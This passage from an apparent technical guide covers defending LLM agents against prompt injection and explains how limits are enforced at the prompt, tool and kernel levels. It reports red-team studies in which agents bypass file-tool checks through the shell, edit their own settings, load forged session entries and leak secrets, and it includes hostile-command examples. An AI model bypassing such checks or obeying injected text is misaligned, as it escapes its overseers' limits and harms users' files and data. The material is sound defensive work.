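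A simpler protection is to keep outside text away from the model that can act. In an example from *L3M* (2026), a separate model with no tools reads a bug report and answers a single question about it. The harness accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes that word to the main agent. A hostile report can cause a wrong answer but can't pass an instruction to the main agent. The report agent could also use a separate model to sort comments into "price", "delivery", "quality" and "other". Its managers would see how many complaints of each kind there were, but not the details.

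CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this separation to whole tasks. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program that calls the tools. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts information from outside text. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call.

The program fixes which tools run, but outside text can still supply their arguments. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asks an agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Someone who can alter the message can substitute another ID. A policy that rejected every ID from a message would also reject the owner's genuine request.

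This helps to explain why CaMeL completes few tasks in some tests. Ma and Schmid ran it on AgentDojo alongside Progent and their own SecureClaw, with 629 attacks and 97 tasks without an attack:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |

Ma and Schmid had to adapt the other two systems to their test, so the table may not show them at their best. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) identifies one requirement that can affect such results. CaMeL writes its program before it sees any tool's output, so developers have to document the format of that output in advance.

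CaMeL still reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, even with newer models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only four to six of 21 Slack tasks with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and 13 to 17 with its policy checks turned off. These checks on data therefore caused most of the loss, rather than the separation of the two models. But the checks were also essential to security. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL without them, and none succeeded with them.

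Meta's Rule of Two offers a quick way to spot dangerous combinations before choosing a detailed policy. It says that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies has all three. Its developer could limit it to mail from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or require approval before it sends anything. An agent's capabilities can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

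Strictly speaking, the report agent also has all three properties, because it reads strangers' comments and private sales data, and it creates files. In Meta's examples, tight controls on a property can satisfy the rule, so creating text files in one folder might be acceptable. Sorting the comments with a separate model would be a clearer solution, because the main agent would no longer read untrusted text.

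Checking each agent separately against the rule can miss a problem when several agents work together. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a payments team in which one agent is allowed to read untrusted text, another to read private data, and a third to make payments. Each agent can satisfy the rule on its own, but the team breaks it if both kinds of information can reach the agent that pays, even through messages from other agents.

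Meta gives no test results for the rule, and warns that it does not prevent ordinary mistakes or replace least privilege.

### Who writes the rules, and what errors cost

The report agent's developer can write all its rules, but several people may set rules for a general assistant. A company may forbid sending customer data outside, a developer may disable a risky tool, and a user may protect a private folder. Progent can apply these policies in order of authority, so a user's rule or a model's proposal cannot restore access that the company has forbidden. Rules in a project's own files should have less authority, because otherwise whoever wrote the project could grant the agent more access.

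A model can draft rules for a new request, but it needs protection from the text that the rules are meant to control. Progent's solver provides some of this protection. *Pincer* (2026) instead uses a separate model that decides each access request using only trusted information. For rules that depend on a file's contents, such as a rule against opening files that contain secrets, Pincer adds a second vote that considers the contents. It grants access only if both votes are in favor, so a hostile file can influence the second vote but cannot overturn a refusal in the first.

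Rules that are too tight stop legitimate work. In PORTICO's tests on real software projects, the agent completed 31 of 42 tasks, compared with all 42 when permissions never expired. Some contracts had ended a permission too early or provided no way to renew it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that, on AgentDojo, strict limits reduced task completion by 13.9 percentage points and an interactive version reduced it by 8.6 points. Users may respond to such failures by choosing a more permissive mode, which can also remove useful limits.

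Rules that are too loose are harder to notice, because PORTICO applies a mistaken permission the same way it applies a correct one. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether different people would write similar ones, so it is unclear how much work it takes to get them right.

Some harmful actions look much like the permitted task. In *Bounded Agents*, 78% of the remaining attacks used the same type of action as the legitimate request. For example, a rule that lets an agent update scheduled payments will not stop a fraudulent update unless the rule also limits the recipient or the amount.

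## Where a limit is enforced: in the prompt, in the tool or on the process

A correct rule can still fail if the wrong part of the system enforces it. Most coding agents have some version of the rule that they may write only in their workspace, the folder they are meant to work in. For the report agent, this is the reports folder. Its developer can put the rule in the model's instructions, in the file tool's code, or on the process that runs the agent.

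### One rule in three positions

Suppose the report agent has both `save_report` and its old shell, and a customer's comment leads the model to write this command:

```
echo 'approved' > /home/dev/invoices/1207.txt
```

A limit *in the prompt* is a sentence such as "Write only in /home/dev/reports". It fails as soon as the model writes a command with a path outside that directory, because the harness runs the command anyway. An injected instruction or an ordinary mistake can cause this. In a long session, the harness can also drop the rule from the model's input when it condenses the conversation to save space.

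The rule *in the tool* is the path check in `save_report`, which rejects any location outside the reports folder. The command above never calls `save_report`, so the check never runs. A check in a tool fails if it has a bug or if another tool can produce the same effect. It can also fail if the agent can edit the harness's code or settings.

When the limit is *on the process*, the kernel checks permission whenever the process tries to open a file for writing. The shell inherits the limit from the process that started it, so the command fails, and so would a Python script. This protection fails if the kernel has a security flaw, if the developer permits the wrong folder, or if a program outside the limit does the writing. For example, the agent could save a script in the workspace, and the developer could later run it outside the limit.

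A limit on the shell's process does not cover file tools that run in the harness. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) lists 15 ways the contents of one protected file can reach a coding agent. According to the vendor's documentation, the agent's built-in file tools follow its permission rules instead of the sandbox. A file blocked only by the sandbox or only by the permission rules may therefore still be available to the agent.

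### Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor

A standard test for such mechanisms comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A malicious user would already have an account and could write programs, so the system had to control what each program could reach as well as keep outsiders away.

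The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every access by a user or program against a list of what that user or program may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

1. It is *tamper-proof*, so the programs it controls cannot change it.
2. It is *always invoked*. If some programs are exempt from the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable.
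3. It is *verifiable*, meaning small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson found that GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, failed all three requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but this check was off while most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

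The same requirements separate the three positions for the workspace rule:

| Position of the rule | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No, the model may not follow it | No, other text in the model's input can override it | No, its effect depends on a neural network |
| File tool | Only when the agent uses that tool | Only if the agent cannot change the harness or its settings | The check may be short, but the harness around it is usually large |
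| Process | Yes, for the process and the programs it starts | Yes, unless the agent gains administrator rights or exploits a kernel flaw | The rule is easy to check, but an ordinary kernel is too large to verify completely |

Li and colleagues reach similar conclusions in their own audit, where prompt rules meet none of the criteria and sandboxes meet all three. But they overrate hooks, which are pieces of code that intercept tool calls before they run. They rate hooks as impossible to bypass in the audit, but note elsewhere that an agent can avoid a rule against `rm` by deleting the file with Python.

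They also use "verifiable" in a weaker sense than Anderson did, to mean that someone can check the policy in advance. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, far too many to meet Anderson's standard. A much smaller kernel, seL4, meets it, because its developers proved mathematically that the kernel works as specified. On an ordinary computer, the main reason to limit the process is that the limit covers every tool.

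A check inside an application can be enough if the application offers no way around it. Anderson thought that a secure database query system was possible even on the computers of 1972, provided that it checked every access and its users could not write programs, though it would still depend on the software underneath. The report agent with only `save_report` is similar, since every write the model can request goes through the path check. A limit on the process is much more necessary for an agent with a shell.

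### The map of 116 mechanisms

Li and colleagues gave each of the 116 operating-system mechanisms in their comparison one of four main verdicts:

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | The agent has an equivalent | Reading files |
| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model or on an incomplete check | A path check that the shell avoids |
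| Missing | 65 | The researchers found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | 14 | A counterpart exists but behaves differently | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its running state |

Nine mechanisms are also labelled "novel" because they raise a problem that operating systems do not have. Tokens, for example, are a computing resource that also costs money.

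The researchers consider a degraded mechanism the most dangerous kind, because the system appears to be protected. Only four of the 11 equivalents are protections, all at the boundary between the agent and the computer; the other seven are ordinary functions. Inside the agent, the researchers found no disk quotas and no way to undo a half-finished task as a unit. The agent keeps a record of its actions but can often edit it.

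The figure of 65 is only a rough measure of danger. The map counts some gaps twice, including the lack of limits on memory and processor use, and some missing items, such as a debugger, have little to do with security. The operating system can also supply some of the missing protections from outside. For instance, a developer can limit the whole agent's memory, although this does not divide the memory fairly between its tasks.

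The researchers tested 25 mechanisms. The results matched their analysis for 16, made it more precise for seven, and changed the verdict from "missing" to "degraded" for two. The verdicts on 84 other mechanisms rest on analysis alone.

### Tests on three coding agents

The experiments used Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Google's Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run used a new container, an isolated environment with its own files, and had no internet access. All three agents used OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol model.

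In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the real model generated the tool calls, and the researchers repeated each test five times. They judged the results by inspecting the container, because tool output could be wrong. In one case, a tool's output indicated a successful deletion when the harness had refused the command.

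The researchers had each of the three agents try to write a harmless file outside the workspace using the file tool, a shell command, a symbolic link and a path containing `..`. In bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval, only Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, including attempts that used the symbolic link or `..`. The shell command succeeded in all three agents.

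When the real model controlled Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. This is good evidence that the file tool's check could not enforce a rule. It is weak evidence of how often a model would break a rule unprompted, because the researchers had asked the model for this file.

In two other modes, the default and one that allows more edits, Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both stopped the outside write.

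The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address before connecting. Codex CLI had no web-fetching tool, so its model used the shell. In all three agents, a shell command could reach an internal host.

In bypass mode, every agent could change its own settings file, and Gemini CLI could also do so in the mode that allows more edits. The researchers did not test whether the agents adopted the new settings. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite the record of their own session. When the researchers added a forged entry in the correct format and resumed the session, all three agents loaded it as a message from the user. Anyone who can write to the session record can therefore give the agent instructions without using a malicious document.

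**Sub-agents.** An agent can start a sub-agent, another agent that does part of its work. In all 45 runs, across all three products and three permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, so the parent could not get around that limit by starting one. But a sub-agent that only had to read a document would still have its parent's permission to write. Codex CLI also passed a sub-agent's report to the parent with a sender label that text in the report could imitate.

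The next table gives results from runs in which the real model chose the actions.

| Result | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its own settings in bypass mode | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Contacted the internal host | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Printed a secret from another process when asked | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Claude Code's zero for the internal host means the model never tried to connect, since the scripted test had already shown that the shell could. All three products used the same model, so the differences probably come from the instructions and tools each product gave it. The researchers did not test the effects of instructions and tools separately.

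With so few runs, the results are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Even five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers did not measure how often attacks succeed, and they ran the agents without their interactive interfaces. Many users of Claude Code and Gemini CLI would also use a different model than the researchers did. The scripted results do not depend on the model, but a new version of any of these products could change them.

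### Flaws in the checks themselves

The file-write experiment shows how an agent can avoid a working check, but a check can also have a bug. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of OpenClaw, the assistant that the compromised version of Cline installed on users' computers. They collected 446 security advisories (public notices of flaws) and the code from before each fix.

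The most common flaw, reported in 77 advisories, was a way to bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 advisories involved path traversal and 15 involved symbolic links, so about one in ten of all the advisories concerned the kind of mistake that could defeat the workspace rule. Sixteen more involved incomplete denylists. We can't use these counts to compare OpenClaw with other agents, because more people look for flaws in a popular program.

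Zhang and colleagues also tested whether automated scanners could find such flaws. They wrote new search rules based on the 229 advisories published before April 2026, then tried them on the 217 published later. With the new rules, the scanner Semgrep detected 66.8% of the later advisories, up from 21.7%, and another scanner, CodeQL, detected 75.1%, up from 13.8%. The rules also enabled Semgrep to find 13 of the 15 symbolic-link flaws in the full collection, all of which it had previously missed.

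This measure was generous because it counted any warning in a file that developers later changed to fix the flaw. The two scanners produced more than 7,000 warnings on OpenClaw's current code. The researchers examined 50 and judged only six correct. Scanning can help developers find mistakes, but it falls far short of the complete analysis that Anderson required. The repository, with 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files, is also too large for such an analysis to be practical.

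A bug in the harness is serious because OpenClaw runs with all the permissions of the person who starts it. A limit on the process would reduce the number of files the faulty code could reach, though it would not fix the bug.

### Attacks on four assistants

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw and three similar assistants. IronClaw is a security-focused version that runs many of its tools in sandboxes. Nanobot has a small codebase. Its sandbox is off by default, but the researchers turned it on. NemoClaw, made by Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

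The researchers designed 16 attacks. The attacker could send the assistant messages or persuade it to install a skill, an add-on that contains instructions and sometimes programs. Before each test, the researchers restored a virtual machine to the same clean state. A monitor in the kernel recorded what the assistant did, such as writing to a protected file. The researchers tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. Some attacks relied on features that not every assistant had, so they did not apply to all of them.

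| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and downloaded programs | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Program files, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
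| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

A sandbox should prevent the attacks on program files, settings and secrets, and most of them failed against the assistants that had one. The exceptions were a change to IronClaw's settings and a leak of NemoClaw's system prompt. OpenClaw did not use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks succeeded against it. Its security audit searched for uses of `eval` but missed them if the parentheses were on a different line, much as LangChain's filter missed equivalent code.

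NemoClaw's sandbox around the whole assistant protected many of the computer's files, but it stopped none of the five attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory. In every assistant tested, one user could obtain another user's secret. When one process handles every user's requests, the kernel cannot identify which user a request is for. A developer could give each user a separate process that can access only that user's files.

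Pirch and colleagues mostly used the recommended default settings, so stricter configurations might have stopped more attacks. They also did not use the coding agents from the experiments above, which they consider more tightly controlled.

### What training still contributes

Training a model to follow rules cannot guarantee that it will obey them, but it can make the model attempt forbidden actions less often. Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks on OpenClaw with other models. All 16 had succeeded with Qwen3.5, but only 11 did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. This reduction is large enough to matter, although the researchers did not adapt the attacks to each new model, so a determined attacker might do better.

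A model can also compensate for a missing check when nobody is attacking it. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a file changed after the agent read it but before the agent wrote its own edit. Only Claude Code's file-writing tool checked for such changes. In all 99 valid runs with the real model, the agent still kept the other change, by rereading the file or adding to the end of it.

The benefits of training and enforcement multiply. The chance that a task leads to a forbidden write is:

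```
P(forbidden write) = P(attempt) × P(limit fails | attempt)
```

If the model attempts a forbidden write in one task out of 1,000, and the limit fails in one attempt out of 100, a forbidden write succeeds in one task out of 100,000. Better training reduces how often the model attempts such writes, including by mistake. But an attacker who knows that the file tool has a check and the shell does not will use the shell, and then the limit fails almost every time.

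Enforcement outside the model was also more consistent across models. In IronClaw, four of the five attacks on program files, settings and secrets failed with every model tested. Training still matters for actions that file permissions cannot prevent, such as writing a false statement in an otherwise valid report.

### The cost of limits on the process

Process limits can make legitimate work harder. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and coding agent on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its strictest policy removed administrator rights, allowed connections only to approved hosts, and made most folders read-only. Linux enforced these limits on the agent and on every program it started.

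Restricted agents had success rates between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points lower than an unrestricted agent, and their average cost per task was between 16% and 167% higher. Some of the drop in success was unavoidable because seven tasks required actions that the policy prohibited. The researchers found solutions that complied with the policy for the other 82.

Most of the drop in task success may come from removing administrator rights rather than from the file rule. With GPT-5.6 Luna, success fell from 71.9% to 56.6% when the agent lost administrator rights, and was only slightly lower, at 53.9%, under the full policy. With Grok 4.5, it fell from 82.0% to 73.0% without administrator rights and was 74.9% under the full policy. Each task ran only three times per setting, so small differences may be due to chance, and the experiments did not test file limits separately.

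The agents were also not told about the restrictions. An agent discovered each restriction only when a command failed, and it might then retry, look for another route or give up. Most of the additional failures were runs that exceeded the time limit or ended with a wrong solution. Stating the workspace rule in the prompt might prevent some of these wasted attempts, and the kernel would still enforce it.

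## What operating-system permissions let an agent's process do

Suppose the managers ask for a different analysis every week, and the developer gives the report agent its shell back so the model can write a small program for each one. The harness can no longer limit the model to a few fixed functions, but the kernel can still restrict the process that runs the model's commands. The examples below cover Linux first, then macOS and Windows.

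### How the kernel checks a request to start a program

Suppose the model's next command is `/srv/report-agent/bin/check-totals`, a program the developer wrote to check that a report's regional figures add up to its total. To run it, the shell first copies its own process with the system call `clone`. The copy then calls `execve`, which replaces the shell program in that process with `check-totals`.

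The Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* and Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* describe what the kernel does next:

1. It starts at the root folder, `/`, and looks up `srv`, `report-agent` and `bin` in turn. The process needs search permission on every folder along the way. If a name belongs to a symbolic link, the kernel follows it, up to a limit of 40 links per path.
2. It finds `check-totals` and checks that this is an ordinary file and that the process has execute permission for it. It also checks for `noexec`, an option with which an administrator can forbid running anything stored on a particular disk.
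3. It reads the start of the file. A compiled program can start directly. If the file is a script that begins with a line such as `#!/usr/bin/python3`, the kernel starts that interpreter and gives it the script's path. The interpreter needs execute permission too.
4. It looks for a set-user-ID bit, a mark on some program files that changes the identity under which they run.
5. It replaces the old program with the new one.

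If a permission is missing, `execve` returns an error and the shell prints "Permission denied".

Each file has nine permission bits, in three sets of three. The first set applies to the file's owner, the second to accounts in the file's group, and the third to everyone else. Within each set, read permission counts as 4, write as 2 and execute as 1, so the whole *mode* can be written as three digits. In mode 750, the owner has all three permissions (4 + 2 + 1), the group can read and execute (4 + 1), and all other accounts have no permissions.

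The kernel uses only one of these digits for any request. If the process's user ID matches the file owner's, the kernel uses the owner's digit. Otherwise, it uses the group's digit if the process belongs to the file's group, and the last digit if not. An owner whose digit is 0 therefore cannot open the file even if everyone else can.

The same bits mean different things on a folder. Read permission lets a process list the names inside, and execute permission is the search permission from step 1. A process with both write and execute permission can create, rename and delete entries. Deleting a file normally depends on the folder's mode, not the file's, so a read-only file in a writable folder can still be deleted.

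The root account, with user ID 0, bypasses almost all of these permission checks. It can read and change any file, and can run any file that has at least one execute bit. The permissions therefore give almost no protection against an agent that runs as root.

### The report agent under its own account

The developer creates an operating-system account and a group, both named `report_agent`, and runs the harness under them. The developer also moves the reports folder out of their home directory, `/home/dev`, to `/srv/reports`. Otherwise, the new account would have needed search permission on `/home/dev`, and the agent could then have opened any file there if the file's mode allowed it and the agent could guess the path.

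| Path | Owner, group | Mode | What the agent's process can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/dev` | dev, dev | 700 | Nothing, whatever the modes of the files inside |
| `/srv/report-agent` and its `bin` folder | dev, report_agent | 750 | List and enter, but not add or delete files |
| `/srv/report-agent/harness.py` | dev, report_agent | 640 | Read |
| `/srv/report-agent/db-password` | dev, report_agent | 640 | Read |
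| `/srv/report-agent/bin/check-totals` | dev, report_agent | 750 | Read and run |
| `/srv/reports` | dev, report_agent | 770 | List, create, rename and delete files |
| `/srv/reports/week-49.txt` | report_agent, report_agent | 644 | Read and change |
| `/usr/bin/python3` | root, root | 755 | Read and run |

The agent owns the reports it creates, and the last digit of their permission mode, 4, lets the developer read them. The same digit applies to other ordinary accounts on the computer, but they cannot reach the files because they cannot enter `/srv/reports`.

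The hostile command that wrote "approved" into one of the developer's invoices now fails at `/home/dev`.

This is a large improvement for very little work, but permission bits are too coarse to enforce the agent's scope, which allowed it to create reports but not to change or delete old ones. The write permission that lets a process add files to a folder also lets it remove them. The developer could work around this with a scheduled job, running under the developer's own account, that copies each finished report to a folder closed to the agent.

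The permission bits also give the same access to any two processes with the same identity. The harness needs to read the database password, so the shell it starts under the same identity can read it too. The password now opens only a read-only account, so the model could use it to read sales data but not to delete any.

File permissions don't restrict network connections, and the agent can still read every file open to all accounts. On a typical Linux system, that includes most of `/etc`, where many programs keep their settings.

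### Running a script without execute permission

The file `harness.py` has mode 640, with no execute bit for anyone. Typing `./harness.py` fails, but `python3 harness.py` works because the kernel checks execute permission on `/usr/bin/python3`, which the agent is allowed to run. Python then opens `harness.py` for reading, as it would any data file. The model can also put code straight into a command with `python3 -c`, so there is no script file to check.

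Execute permission limits which program files the kernel will start, but not which instructions an interpreter carries out. Removing it from a script therefore does little if the agent can run Python or a shell.

Recent versions of Linux offer interpreters a way to close this gap, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) explains. Before running a script, an interpreter can call `execveat` with the flag `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`. The kernel then makes its usual checks and reports whether it would allow the file to run, without starting it. Two settings on the process determine how the interpreter should use the answer:

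| `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` | `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` | Script files | Code given directly, as with `python3 -c` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run all (the default) | Run |
| On | Off | Run only those that pass the check | Run |
| Off | On | Run all | Refuse |
| On | On | Run only those that pass the check | Refuse |

A program that starts other programs can lock these settings so that they stay on.

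The protection works only if the interpreter performs the check. The kernel cannot detect that the bytes Python is reading are a program, so a version of Python without the check would run the script anyway. An agent that can save a file and make it executable could also run its own interpreter. The documentation therefore advises administrators to ensure that no file is both writable and executable.

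With both settings on, an agent could run only the developer's scripts. That would have been enough for the report agent when its work never changed. But its harness now passes each command to `sh -c`, and a shell that enforced the settings would reject every one.

### What child processes inherit

A process created with `clone` starts with its parent's user identity, groups and current folder, and `execve` normally leaves these unchanged. The model therefore cannot get around the account's limits by having one program start another.

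A process can read a file that its account has no permission to open if it inherits the file already open. The kernel checks permission when a process opens a file, not each time it reads from it, and files stay open across `execve` by default. For example, if the harness opens the password file, then starts a shell under a stricter account and passes on the open file, the shell can read it. Programmers avoid this by marking files to close when a new program starts.

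The set-user-ID bit in step 4 is an exception to ordinary inheritance. For example, any user can run `sudo`, but its file belongs to root and has this bit, so `execve` gives the process root's identity. `sudo` is then supposed to check whether the user may act as root. A flaw in `sudo` could let the agent gain control of the whole computer.

A process can rule this out in advance with one call:

```c
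prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
```

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, any process can set the `no_new_privs` flag, its children inherit it, and nothing can unset it. Once the flag is set, `execve` cannot grant a process any privilege it didn't already have. The kernel ignores the set-user-ID bit, so `sudo` still starts but runs with the agent's own user ID. The harness should set the flag in the new process before the shell starts.

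The flag covers only rights gained through `execve`. Another process can still pass the agent an open file, and a privileged service that is already running can still act on the agent's requests. Docker, a program for running containers, has such a service, which takes commands through a socket (a channel between processes). Anthropic warns that access to this socket effectively gives a sandboxed command access to the whole computer.

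### Landlock, seccomp and namespaces

The harness can place further limits on the shell without accepting them itself. Linux has several mechanisms for this, which control different things.

**Landlock** restricts files and some network access. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains that any process can use it, without administrator rights, to restrict itself and its future children. The process first lists the kinds of access it wants to control. The kernel then denies all of them except where a rule allows one. The report agent's shell could have these rules, along with access to a few system files that most programs need, such as `/dev/null`:

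```text
/usr                     read, execute
/srv/report-agent/bin    read, execute
/srv/reports             read, write, truncate, create files
TCP and UDP              no ports
```

An action must satisfy both the ordinary permission bits and the process's own sets of rules. A process can stack up to 16 of these sets but can never remove one.

Under these rules, the shell cannot read the password file, because `/srv/report-agent/db-password` is outside the permitted folders. Landlock also prevents the shell from inspecting the harness's memory, which might contain the password. The shell cannot directly run a program saved in the reports folder, because the rule for that folder does not allow execution. As with permission bits, however, Python could read a script there and run it.

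Landlock has separate rights for creating and deleting files, so the agent can now add a report without being able to delete one. But putting content in a new file requires the right to write, which also allows the agent to change existing files, so the developer's copying job is still useful.

Landlock's network rules refer to ports, not hosts, so a shell with permission to use port 443 for one website could connect to that port on any other site. Landlock also has no rules for the time of day or for a file's size or contents.

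The rights Landlock can restrict depend on the Linux version. Early versions of Landlock could not block truncation, so a process that Landlock barred from writing to a file could still empty it if the file's permission bits allowed writing. Salaün advises programs to use whatever protection the running kernel supports, so the same policy may be weaker on an older kernel.

**Seccomp** filters system calls by their number and arguments. It can prevent a process from loading kernel modules, mounting disks or creating internet sockets. But it cannot allow one file and refuse another, because the argument for opening a file is the location in memory where the path is stored, and a seccomp filter cannot read that memory. If it could, a program might pass the check and then change the path before the kernel used it. For the same reason, a filter cannot check which address a process is trying to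 connect to.

System call filtering is meant to reduce how much of the kernel a program can use, and therefore how many kernel flaws it could exploit. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that this filtering "isn't a sandbox."

**Namespaces** control what a process can see. A process can have its own file tree, list of processes or network, separate from the rest of the computer. Bubblewrap is a small program that sets up namespaces and then starts a command inside them:

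```sh
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr \
      --symlink usr/bin /bin \
      --symlink usr/lib /lib \
      --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --ro-bind /srv/report-agent/bin /srv/report-agent/bin \
      --bind /srv/reports /srv/reports \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc \
      --unshare-pid --unshare-net --die-with-parent \
      /bin/sh
```

In this shell, `/home/dev` does not exist. The `--ro-bind` option makes a folder visible but read-only, and `--bind` makes a folder visible and writable. The two `--unshare` options hide other processes and give the shell a network with no connection to the outside.

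The choices are coarse. A folder is either read-only or writable, and no setting lets a command create files but not delete them. The network is either connected or not, so a developer who wants to allow only certain hosts has to run a proxy outside the namespace and give the command a route to it.

Salaün points out that namespaces were never meant for access control, and that their complexity can cause security problems when untrusted programs can manipulate them. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has blocked bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs unless an administrator adds an exception. *Landlock*, in the newest Linux kernel documentation, lists a permission for using namespaces, so a Landlock policy can restrict them.

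### Seatbelt on macOS and access lists on Windows

Seatbelt, the sandbox framework in macOS, takes a profile of allowed and denied operations and applies it to a process and its children. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* gives a simplified version of the profile Codex uses. This version denies everything by default, then allows reading anywhere and writing in the project folder, except in `.git` and `.codex`. It also denies all network access.

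A Seatbelt profile can limit a program to one local port, but it can't filter connections by website name. Claude Code therefore uses Seatbelt to block every connection except the one to its own proxy, which checks the names. Claude Code also blocks Apple Events, the messages that let one Mac application control another, because a command that could send them could start an application outside the sandbox and use it to do what the sandbox blocks.

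Windows has no ready-made sandbox suited to a coding agent, David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. His team at OpenAI considered AppContainer, which limits an application to resources its developer declares in advance. That works for an application with a fixed purpose, but a coding agent may need Git, Python, a package manager and whatever else a project uses. Another option, Windows Sandbox, runs a separate temporary desktop, away from the user's own files and tools, and is not available on Windows Home.

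The team instead built a sandbox from access control lists, which record the accounts and groups that may use each file. Windows identifies each of these by a security identifier, and a program can create extra identifiers that belong to no real user. Codex creates one named `sandbox-write` and gives it permission to write in the workspace. It then runs commands under a *write-restricted token*, a form of process identity for which Windows makes two checks on every write:

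```text
write allowed = the user may write
                AND (Everyone, the login session or sandbox-write may write)
```

The developer's documents fail the second condition unless their access lists are unusually open. A folder that Everyone may change stays writable, however.

Network access was harder to restrict. The first version set environment variables that pointed download tools at a dead address. This stopped tools that used the variables, but any program could ignore them and connect directly. Windows Firewall could block connections reliably, but its rules could not target a process with this kind of token. They could target a user account, so the team created two accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and blocked outgoing connections for the first. This is the same idea as giving the report agent its own account. Setup requires an administrator's permission,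 and Codex also has to grant the new accounts access to files that the real user could already read.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container packages a program with its own file tree and runs it using namespaces, system-call filters and limits on memory and processor time. The container shares the host's kernel, so a program that exploits a flaw in that kernel may be able to reach everything on the host.

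A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over this kernel still has to find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Google's gVisor takes an intermediate approach, in which a substitute kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's system calls. Some build tools run more slowly on gVisor or do not work at all.

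The start-up times below are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*:

| Method | Kernel that handles the program's system calls | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap or the similar tool Firejail | The host's | 30 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | Its own | 100 ms |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel, with the host's underneath | 200 ms |
| Docker container without administrator rights | The host's | 300 ms |

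A virtual machine is the better choice when the code may be malicious or when strangers share the computer. It takes more work to set up because it needs hardware support, its own system files and a way to exchange files with the host.

Neither kind of isolation protects what the developer puts inside. If the report agent's container includes the developer's home folder, the agent can delete that folder without escaping the container. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* similarly warns that when Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including Codex's login credentials. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for groups of users who must not share data, which would address the leaks between users that Pirch and colleagues found.

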